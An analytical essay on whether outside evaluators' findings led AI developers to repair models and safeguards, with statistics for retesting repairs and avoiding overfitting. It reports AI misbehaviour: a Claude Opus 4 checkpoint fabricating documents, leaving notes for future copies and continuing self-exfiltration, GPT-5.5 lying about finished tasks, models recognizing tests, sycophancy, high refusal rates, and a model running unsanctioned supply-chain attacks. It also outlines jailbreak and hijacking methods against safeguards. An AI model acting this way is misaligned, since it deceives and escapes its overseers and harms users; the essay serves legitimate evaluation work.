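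CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, though CyberScoop attributes this judgment to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI's staff then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

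This is the best evidence that an outside finding changed a released product. OpenAI names CAISI's report as the reason for the repair, and one day leaves hardly any time for another cause. Only a retest is missing, since OpenAI gives no figure for the attack's success rate after the repair. A retest would have taken few attempts. If an attack works half the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row without any repair is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten failed attempts by CAISI would have been convincing evidence that the original attack no longer worked as before.

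The speed also suggests that OpenAI's engineers changed the software around the model instead of retraining it. The flaws were partly of a kind that software companies have repaired for decades.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer and covered more. From May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI had access to helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and prototypes of the safeguards. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

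UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to corrections to OpenAI's policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers. One group of flaws let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to prevent this. It also used a set of UK AISI's jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of change, how many led to none, or how long the changes took.

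UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI, the institute believes the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. This is encouraging, especially as the testers had help that no real attacker would get. But OpenAI gives no success rates or hours of work from the beginning and end of the period, so readers can't judge how much harder the attacks became. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but leaves the details to the companies, so the institute's verdict is public only through OpenAI's account.

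Others also attacked these safeguards. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, and work with other outside organizations. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. UK AISI's reports are the most likely cause of the specific repairs that OpenAI links to them. The general improvement probably had several causes, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much UK AISI contributed.

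Anthropic published a parallel account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They could see the classifiers' scores for each message, which helped them refine their attacks. Anthropic patched a weakness that let certain false statements in a text get past the classifiers, and improved the classifiers' ability to recognize disguised harmful requests. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

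The testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to hide them from the classifiers. Anthropic says this finding led it to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying class of attack instead of blocking the single example. Outsiders should hope for broad repairs like this one. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it received, how long repairs took or what later tests found. Readers can be fairly confident that the finding influenced the new design, but they have no evidence of how well the design works.

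### The early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint

These repairs changed the products and filters around a model. Apollo Research's 2025 work on Claude Opus 4 concerned the model's own behaviour. Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early checkpoint for sabotage and deception, in scenarios where deceiving people would help the model reach a goal. Most of the scenarios included an instruction to pursue the goal "at any cost".

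Apollo found more strategic deception in Anthropic's checkpoint than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the model fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, even internally.

In the model's system card, Anthropic writes that these results largely matched what its own staff had already seen. It attributes most of the deception to the checkpoint's broader tendency to obey harmful system prompts. For example, when a system prompt told the checkpoint to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, it tried to buy drugs and stolen identities. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but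 didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it made several other changes to the training.

The final model behaved very differently from the early checkpoints in Anthropic's tests. In one set, a system prompt asked for help selling sham medical products through a medical advice app. The early checkpoints complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had. This is the largest documented change to a model among the cases here in which an outsider reported a failure before release.

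Apollo's contribution to that change is much less certain. Anthropic already knew about the fault, and says its own tests started the investigation that led to the missing dataset. Apollo's warning may have made the repair more urgent, because Anthropic calls the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". But Anthropic would very likely have acted anyway, because it had watched its model shop for weapons-grade nuclear material in a simulation.

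Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios it had run itself, it believed the model now behaved roughly like its other released models. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again after such a warning. The criticism is fair, because comparing the two checkpoints would have been informative. Anthropic says that artificial details in Apollo's scenarios, such as toy company names, make it hard to judge the absolute level of risk, but the same details would have been present in both rounds of testing.

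Anthropic didn't have time to fix every problem its own tests found in Claude Opus 4. In simulations where the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and acknowledges that the behaviour is still largely present in the final model. It released the model partly because it believed its security could prevent such an escape. A problem reported from outside at that stage will probably also remain in the released model, even if the developer fully accepts the report.

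### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments concerned whether a malicious user could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to reach OpenAI's "High" level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper with preliminary results on another model, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests (METR, 2025). OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table gives METR's own count of what OpenAI did in response.

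| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | Other ones adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to bring out the model's full ability | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Measures to reduce risk | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Requests for other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

OpenAI adopted most of METR's urgent recommendations and about a quarter of the rest, so it seems to have followed METR's priorities. OpenAI says it adopted nine recommendations, but METR counts eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed.

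ProtocolQA, a test in which a model looks for mistakes in laboratory instructions, was important to the review. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 model had not already outperformed experts. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version had made models look more capable than they were, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

METR also advised OpenAI to train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added a dataset of real laboratory instructions into which o3 had deliberately put errors, and METR counts this as advice that OpenAI took. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, say they built the dataset because their own early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding such errors. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI's staff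 may have noticed the weakness before METR confirmed it, or the advice may have turned a vague plan into a definite one.

An outsider could settle the question by comparing OpenAI's early draft with the published paper. METR had both, and its post originally mentioned differences between them on another of its recommendations. OpenAI considers unpublished drafts confidential and asked METR to remove that passage. METR agreed and says the edit did not alter its conclusions, but readers lost some of the most direct evidence of what OpenAI changed during the review.

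METR recommended that OpenAI provide clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had preset internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR therefore classes the recommendation as only partly addressed. The disagreement is public because METR was able to publish it.

The review improved OpenAI's risk tests, but there is no sign that it changed the model. Even after the additional training, gpt-oss was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, and the improved tests made that decision better informed. Nobody had asked METR whether the release was wise.

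### How OpenAI overrode its testers on GPT-4o

A warning can reach the right people and still not stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that an update had to pass before release. It decided to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

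These testers worked for OpenAI, but an outside evaluator with the same vague unease would probably have been no more persuasive. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. A report that quoted this rule and showed how often the old and new versions broke it would have been much harder to dismiss.

User feedback had also helped cause the fault. For this update, OpenAI had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. For example, if 1,000 users describe reckless plans to leave their jobs, praising the plans might earn 80 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, while pointing out the risks might earn 50 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. A model trained on these ratings would learn to praise reckless plans, even though every rating was honest. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened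 the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Outsiders' complaints therefore helped change a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and did so within days, faster than most formal reports do. OpenAI could make the repair quickly because it still had an earlier version to restore.

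OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. By August it had published its first sycophancy evaluations, with GPT-5, so it kept part of its promise, but outsiders can't see whether testers' doubts have stopped a release since then.

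### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Sycophancy remained a problem after OpenAI returned to the earlier GPT-4o. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its own safety tests on four of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could study the models themselves. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In long simulated conversations, models often questioned a user's apparent delusions at first but encouraged them after a few more messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were also more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful requests.

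OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings on August 27, OpenAI (2025) said the new model was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. A reader of both reports could easily conclude that Anthropic had found the faults and OpenAI had then fixed them.

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Anthropic's findings changed GPT-5. Anthropic's tests ended only about a month before GPT-5's release, and post-training repairs can take weeks to months. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing them but don't say when, so OpenAI may have finished most of GPT-5's training before it saw Anthropic's findings. Anthropic also did its testing before GPT-5 became available, and there was no retest.

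OpenAI doesn't claim that the exercise caused the improvements. It credits part of the progress to reasoning and a new training method called Safe Completions. It says Anthropic's findings on misuse were broadly in line with work it was already doing, and that sycophancy was already a major focus, which is easy to believe after the events of April. OpenAI says the exercise mostly confirmed its priorities and gave it unfamiliar scenarios to learn from. That confirmation may have kept OpenAI from moving money and staff to other problems, but there would be almost no evidence of this.

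OpenAI could have looked for a direct effect by comparing failures that Anthropic reported with similar failures that nobody reported. Suppose GPT-4.1 helps with 30% of the harmful requests in each group. If GPT-5 helps with 10% of both, the report made no visible difference. If GPT-5 helps with 5% of the reported kind and 15% of the unreported kind, the report may explain the 10-percentage-point difference. This comparison could still miss the effect of a report that led the developer to fix the whole class of failure, because results on the unreported requests would improve too.

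Anthropic is similarly cautious about what it gained. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's results helped them learn about the limitations of Anthropic's models, and that testing OpenAI's models helped them improve their own tools. OpenAI had found, for instance, that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. Anthropic's staff could use such a result to adjust a later model, but learning about a limitation does not show that they fixed it.

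### How the cases compare

The table applies the four tests to each case. For GPT-4o, the outside finding is the users' complaints after the release.

| Case | What changed | Finding came first | Developer names it as a reason | Retest shows a difference | Other causes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | Product security | Yes | Yes | No published result | Yes |
| UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards | Classifiers, enforcement, product settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only in OpenAI's words and without figures | Yes for particular repairs, no for the overall improvement |
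| CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic's classifiers | Classifiers and the design of the safeguards | Yes | Yes | No published result | Probably, for the repairs Anthropic describes |
| Apollo and Claude Opus 4 | The model's training | Yes | Not clearly | Yes on Anthropic's tests, unknown on Apollo's | No |
| METR and gpt-oss | OpenAI's risk tests | Yes | Yes, for the advice it recorded as adopted | Yes, in METR's check of the published paper | Mixed |
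| Users and GPT-4o | OpenAI withdrew the update | Yes | Yes, with internal signals | No published figures | Partly |
| Anthropic and GPT-5 | Nothing that can be traced to the exercise | Unclear | No | No | No |

The evidence that outside findings have led to changes is much stronger for products and safeguards than for how a model itself behaves. This is partly because repairs to safeguards are easier to trace to a report. A flaw in a filter is narrow, and an engineer can often fix it soon after the report arrives. Training draws on thousands of examples and many teams' concerns, so even the people who do it may not know which report led to a change. Outside findings could be influencing training more than anyone can prove.

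### Which cases become public

Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who choose what to publish. OpenAI says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that findings from adversarial testing "often" lead it to refine instructions, retrain a model or add safeguards to a product. It doesn't say how many findings it received or how many it acted on.

Published successes show that outside findings can lead to repairs, but not how often they do. Suppose one developer receives 60 outside reports in a year, makes repairs in response to 40, and describes its four best repairs in a blog post. Another also receives 60, makes repairs in response to six, and describes four. The two posts could look identical, although the first developer acted on 67% of its reports and the second on 10%.

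Declined reports seldom become public. A company has little reason to announce that it rejected a warning, and an evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to disclose it. Testers, like companies, can also have reasons to publicize successes. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all published their accounts of the 2025 work on the same day. The companies wanted to show that they take safety seriously, and the institute presumably wanted to show that its work is useful. These motives don't make the accounts false, but none of the three had much reason to discuss reports that didn't lead to changes.

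The published record can also leave out successes. A developer may hide a security repair so that attackers don't learn about the flaw, or describe a change as its own idea. Repairs have continued since 2025. For example, OpenAI repaired its monitoring after the METR and Redwood pilot, and GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI got past them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats that the company's work with the two government institutes led to "concrete improvements", but describes no further ones. Developers have therefore probably made more repairs than the public record shows, though the share of reports that succeed is probably lower than the published stories suggest.

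Only two of the developers' records described so far give both the number of outside reports or recommendations and the number that led to a change. Google changed a product after about one in six of the early reports it received on generative AI, and OpenAI adopted about half of METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss. The rates aren't comparable, because anyone could send Google a report, while OpenAI invited METR and told it what kind of advice OpenAI could use. A developer could publish yearly totals for all its channels, showing how many reports it received, reproduced and declined, and how many led to a fix, without revealing how any attack works.

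## Testing whether the repair worked

When a developer counts a report as fixed, the model may have stopped failing in general, or only on the cases in the report. Suppose the contributor with the allergy test expands it to 400 questions about dishes with hidden allergens. The chatbot recommends the dish in 80 of them, or 20%, and she sends the developer all 80. The developer trains the chatbot on these failures and runs the 400 questions again, and the failure rate is now 0%. There are three possible explanations:

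- The developer has repaired the cause, and the chatbot now checks the ingredients of any dish before it gives advice.
- The chatbot has learned the answers to the 80 reported questions but still fails 20% of new ones.
- The chatbot has learned to recognize questions that look like a test. It answers those carefully but is as careless as before with ordinary users.

The table shows the failure rates that each explanation predicts.

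| Explanation | The 400 original questions | New questions in the same style | Conversations with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer repaired the cause | 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| The developer repaired only the reported cases | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| The chatbot recognizes the test | 0% | About 0% | 20% |

New questions can expose a repair that covers only the reported cases. To expose a chatbot that recognizes tests, the questions must also look like messages from real users.

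A developer that reruns only the failures can appear to make progress without changing the chatbot. If every question has a 20% chance of a bad answer on any run, 80 questions that failed on the first run will produce only about 16 bad answers on the second. Their failure rate will seem to have dropped from 100% to 20%.

A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) may have this problem. To measure factual errors, OpenAI used conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a mistake. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. A new model that made as many mistakes as the old ones, but on different questions, would also do better on this set. Adding conversations that nobody had flagged would make the comparison fairer.

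### Held-out cases

Held-out cases are test cases that the evaluator withholds from the developer to check a repair. The contributor could randomly divide her 400 questions into two halves before testing any of them. She would run one half, report the roughly 40 failures she found, and withhold the other 200 questions until the developer had finished the repair. Because the division was random, the original failure rate should be about 20% in both halves, so she doesn't need to run the held-out half in advance, which would send those questions to the developer's servers.

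About 40 of the held-out questions should fail if the repair did nothing for new questions, and about 20 if it halved the failure rate. Twenty failures would give a 95% interval of 6.6% to 14.9% for the failure rate, which excludes the original 20%. Luck can still hide a real improvement. A repair that halves the rate will produce a statistically significant drop about 80% of the time, but one that only reduces it to 15% will do so about a quarter of the time.

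The contributor should keep all the questions about one dish in the same half. If marzipan appears in both, the developer can use the reported questions to fix the chatbot's answers about marzipan and improve its score on the held-out ones, even if it still gets satay wrong. The contributor could also hold out every question about one allergy, such as fish, to see how far the repair extends.

She may instead write new questions after the repair, but these could be easier than the old ones. If the repaired chatbot fails 10% of them, the old version might fail 10% too, which would mean the repair achieved nothing. She can check by running both versions on the new questions, if the developer still gives her access to the old one.

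### How many runs a retest needs

If a model completes 300 fresh runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. This calculation gives only an upper limit. The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.3%. The table gives the number of runs for other aims.

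| What the evaluator wants to show | Fresh runs needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 5% | 59 with no failures |
| The rate is below 1% | About 300 with no failures, or 473 with one |
| The rate is below 0.1% | About 3,000 with no failures |
| The rate has fallen from 20% to 10% | About 200 before the repair and 200 after |
| The rate has fallen from 20% to 15% | About 900 before the repair and 900 after |

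The last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. An evaluator who requires zero failures may reject a good repair. A model that fails 0.5% of the time meets the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The evaluator should decide in advance how many failures she will accept and how many runs that requires.

The runs should also cover many different questions, since 300 good answers about marzipan show nothing about other dishes.

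Evaluators can save money by stopping an evaluation early, but they need a suitable rule for when to stop. An evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks good will tend to stop after a lucky streak and overstate how well the repair worked. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop instead keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

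For jailbreaks, the time experts need to find one that works is more informative than the share of known attacks that still work, because attackers will look for new jailbreaks instead of repeating old ones. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The time needed depends heavily on the experts' skill and luck, so the same team, or several teams, should try before and after the repair.

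### Why repeated feedback wears out a test

Suppose the contributor scores each new version of the chatbot on her 200 held-out questions and tells the developer only the score. The developer can still overfit to the questions, which means improving the score in ways that don't carry over to other questions.

In an extreme example, a developer that knows nothing about food has to judge whether each of 200 dishes is safe, and it submits lists of random answers. Each list scores about 50%, give or take a few points. If the developer submits 100 lists and publishes the best score, it can claim about 59%. It can reach about 71% by using the scores to build a new list. To do this, it reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then gives each dish the most common answer across all 100 lists. The developer still knows nothing about food, so it would get about half of any other dishes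 wrong.

The developer could have written the 100 random lists in advance, but it could write the combined list only after seeing their scores. Statisticians call a question adaptive when it depends on earlier answers. For a test with n cases and k questions, where each question is a request for a score, the largest error grows roughly as follows:

- Questions fixed in advance: √(log k ÷ n)
- Adaptive questions, in the worst case: √(k ÷ n)

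Going from 10 questions to 100 multiplies the error by about 1.4 if the developer chose them all in advance, but by up to 3.2 if the questions are adaptive, meaning that the developer chooses them after seeing earlier results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows the same difference in the number of test cases needed. An evaluator who returns ordinary scores may need test cases in proportion to the number of adaptive questions, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number if the questions are chosen in advance.

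The damage from reusing a test varies in practice. Dwork and colleagues say that Kaggle competitions often show significant overfitting when the organizers rescore the best entries on unused data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, attacked Kaggle's scoring method and found that its accuracy fell rapidly as they submitted more entries. But they found little overfitting among the real entries in one photo-quality contest. A developer that retests an honest repair five times will therefore probably do the test little harm. The risk is much greater with automated researchers like Anthropic's, which tried roughly 150 methods against the same scores.

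#### Making the held-out cases last longer

The textbook remedy is to use new questions for every retest. The contributor could divide her 200 questions into eight groups of 25 and use one group each time, but 25 questions can hardly distinguish a 20% failure rate from 10%. Dwork and colleagues proved that she can do better by adding a small random error to each score, so that the number of questions she needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of scores she reports. For another of their methods, the number of questions needed depends mainly on the number of rounds of feedback, so submitting 20 versions together weakens the test less than submitting them one by one. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later improved the known bounds on how many questions such methods need.

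Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Suppose the chatbot's best failure rate so far is 20% and the contributor sets a margin of 5 percentage points. If the next version fails 17% of the questions, she reports 20% again. If a later version fails 12%, she reports 10%, the nearest multiple of five. The developer can't build on small, lucky improvements because it never sees them. The error in the reported best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions, at worst as the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions.

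The developer also loses some useful information. An engineer who made a real improvement from 20% to 17% would hear that nothing had changed. The Ladder can also fail if one developer submits under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases it needs rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If three of the developer's teams ask for scores, the contributor should therefore treat them as one participant.

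Sometimes it is better to replace the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws were already public, OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, which is good evidence that its ability did not come only from having seen the old answers. But with only 20 cases, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true success rate of 86%.

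### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena should be harder to overfit than a fixed test because users keep writing new prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers could still overfit to it, because some tested many model versions privately and received a large share of the users' prompts. The analysis covers about two million votes on 243 models.

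#### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer that does this can publish the highest-scoring version and keep the other scores private. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

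LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 20 points too high on average.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the Arena's first replies on social media failed to address this point. The organizers did so in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They estimate a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say it shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the published model. They also object to a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains. The criticism is fair, because the simulated gain depends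 on how much the versions are assumed to differ. Singh and colleagues describe it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

LMArena is probably right that the gain is small once enough new votes arrive, but a developer can advertise its high score before then. LMArena therefore planned that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. Those votes would serve the same purpose as held-out cases, because the developer couldn't have used them to choose which version to release. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every version's score permanently. An evaluator who tests several attempted repairs could also publish every score, including those of versions the developer discarded.

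#### Training on the users' prompts

Developers that connect their own models to the Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts can help with future ones because users repeat themselves. Of the December 2024 prompts the researchers examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

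They then trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. A language model judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
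| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result doesn't apply to the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But similar rankings of existing models don't guarantee that training on Arena data would raise both scores equally.

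The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting. A model could learn to write much better answers to users' questions without learning more of the facts that a multiple-choice test covers. A better check would be to test the model on new prompts from people who don't use the Arena. If it also improved on those, the training would have made it more useful. The experiment does show that access to prompts from a test can greatly improve a model's results on similar prompts, which is a good reason for evaluators to hold some prompts back.

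Both sides have interests in the dispute. Singh and several of her colleagues work for Cohere, which competes with larger developers on the Arena, and LMArena's reputation depends on the leaderboard.

### When the model recognizes the test

Held-out cases can't detect a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a set of principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

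Because the evaluations were new to the models, the improvement was very unlikely to come from memorized answers. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, and that making the models less aware increased them, so the researchers couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

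Test awareness would have to be extremely common to explain the whole drop in covert actions. Suppose o3 never recognized tests before the training, and the training only taught it to recognize them and behave perfectly when it did. It would have to recognize about 97% of the tests to reduce covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. A lower rate could still explain much of the drop. A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it.

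#### Later models

Apollo tested OpenAI's later models for both problems. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized an alignment test in 11.7% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from an early version of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of covert action. GPT-5.5 is a different model, so these results don't show that the 2025 training wore off. But they do show that a model can have a low rate of deception on most tests and a high rate on one, so an evaluator should check each kind of task separately.

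The trend may differ for other developers. According to Nexairi's summary of an April 2026 UK AISI study, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, but the study also found that the models couldn't reliably distinguish its tests from real use.

#### Making the retest realistic

The evaluator can check the retest's transcripts for signs that the model recognized it was being tested. Suppose a repaired model fails 12 of 300 runs, or 4%, and its reasoning mentions being tested in 60 runs, none of which fail. The failure rate in the other 240 runs is 5%, which is probably closer to what users will experience. This correction is imperfect, because the model may have recognized other tests without mentioning it, and the runs in which it did mention being tested may also have been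 easier.

A model is less likely to recognise a test built from real use. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue recorded coding sessions of its own staff from a fixed point, with simulated tool responses. It then asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, and that model picked the real session only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the simulated sessions, GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, though almost all the misbehaviour was minor. Results from such tests are more convincing than those from an obviously artificial scenario, but outsiders rarely have the records needed to run them.

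The results of a retest depend on the situations the evaluator chooses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about other situations. UK AISI later found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both results can be correct, because a model may misbehave less in everyday coding but exceed its limits more often during a cyber exercise.

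### The unconfirmed repair of GPT-5.5

Sometimes a developer reports repairing a failure that an outside evaluator found, but the evaluator never gets to test the repair. This happened after the METR and Redwood pilot and with GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse. Before OpenAI released the model in April 2026, UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious test requests OpenAI supplied, even in longer tasks where the model used tools.

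OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards and gave UK AISI another version to test. That version had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. A configuration is the exact system under test, including the model, its safeguards and its settings. If the evaluator's copy lacks an updated filter, for example, a successful attack on it is weak evidence about the product users will get, and a failed attack may be too.

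OpenAI also hired outside testers for separate campaigns, and says the final configuration blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. But this retest used known cases, so it would give the same result whether OpenAI had repaired the underlying weakness or only adjusted its filters to catch those particular attacks. OpenAI says later configurations were more robust against previously observed jailbreak strategies, which suggests a somewhat broader repair, but it gives no figures for new strategies.

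In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim wrote that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the updated safeguards might work and that OpenAI's monitoring and account bans provide further protection. His criticism is persuasive, because UK AISI had already shown that it could defeat the earlier safeguards in six hours and was well placed to try again. The configuration problem may have been an honest mistake, but OpenAI chose to release the model without that test.

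A useful retest would have had three parts. UK AISI could first have sent a few requests that only the updated safeguards should block, to confirm that it had the right configuration. It could then have repeated the original jailbreak on all of OpenAI's requests. Finally, the same experts could have spent well over six hours looking for a new jailbreak. If they had found one within six hours, the repair would have done little to slow a skilled attacker.

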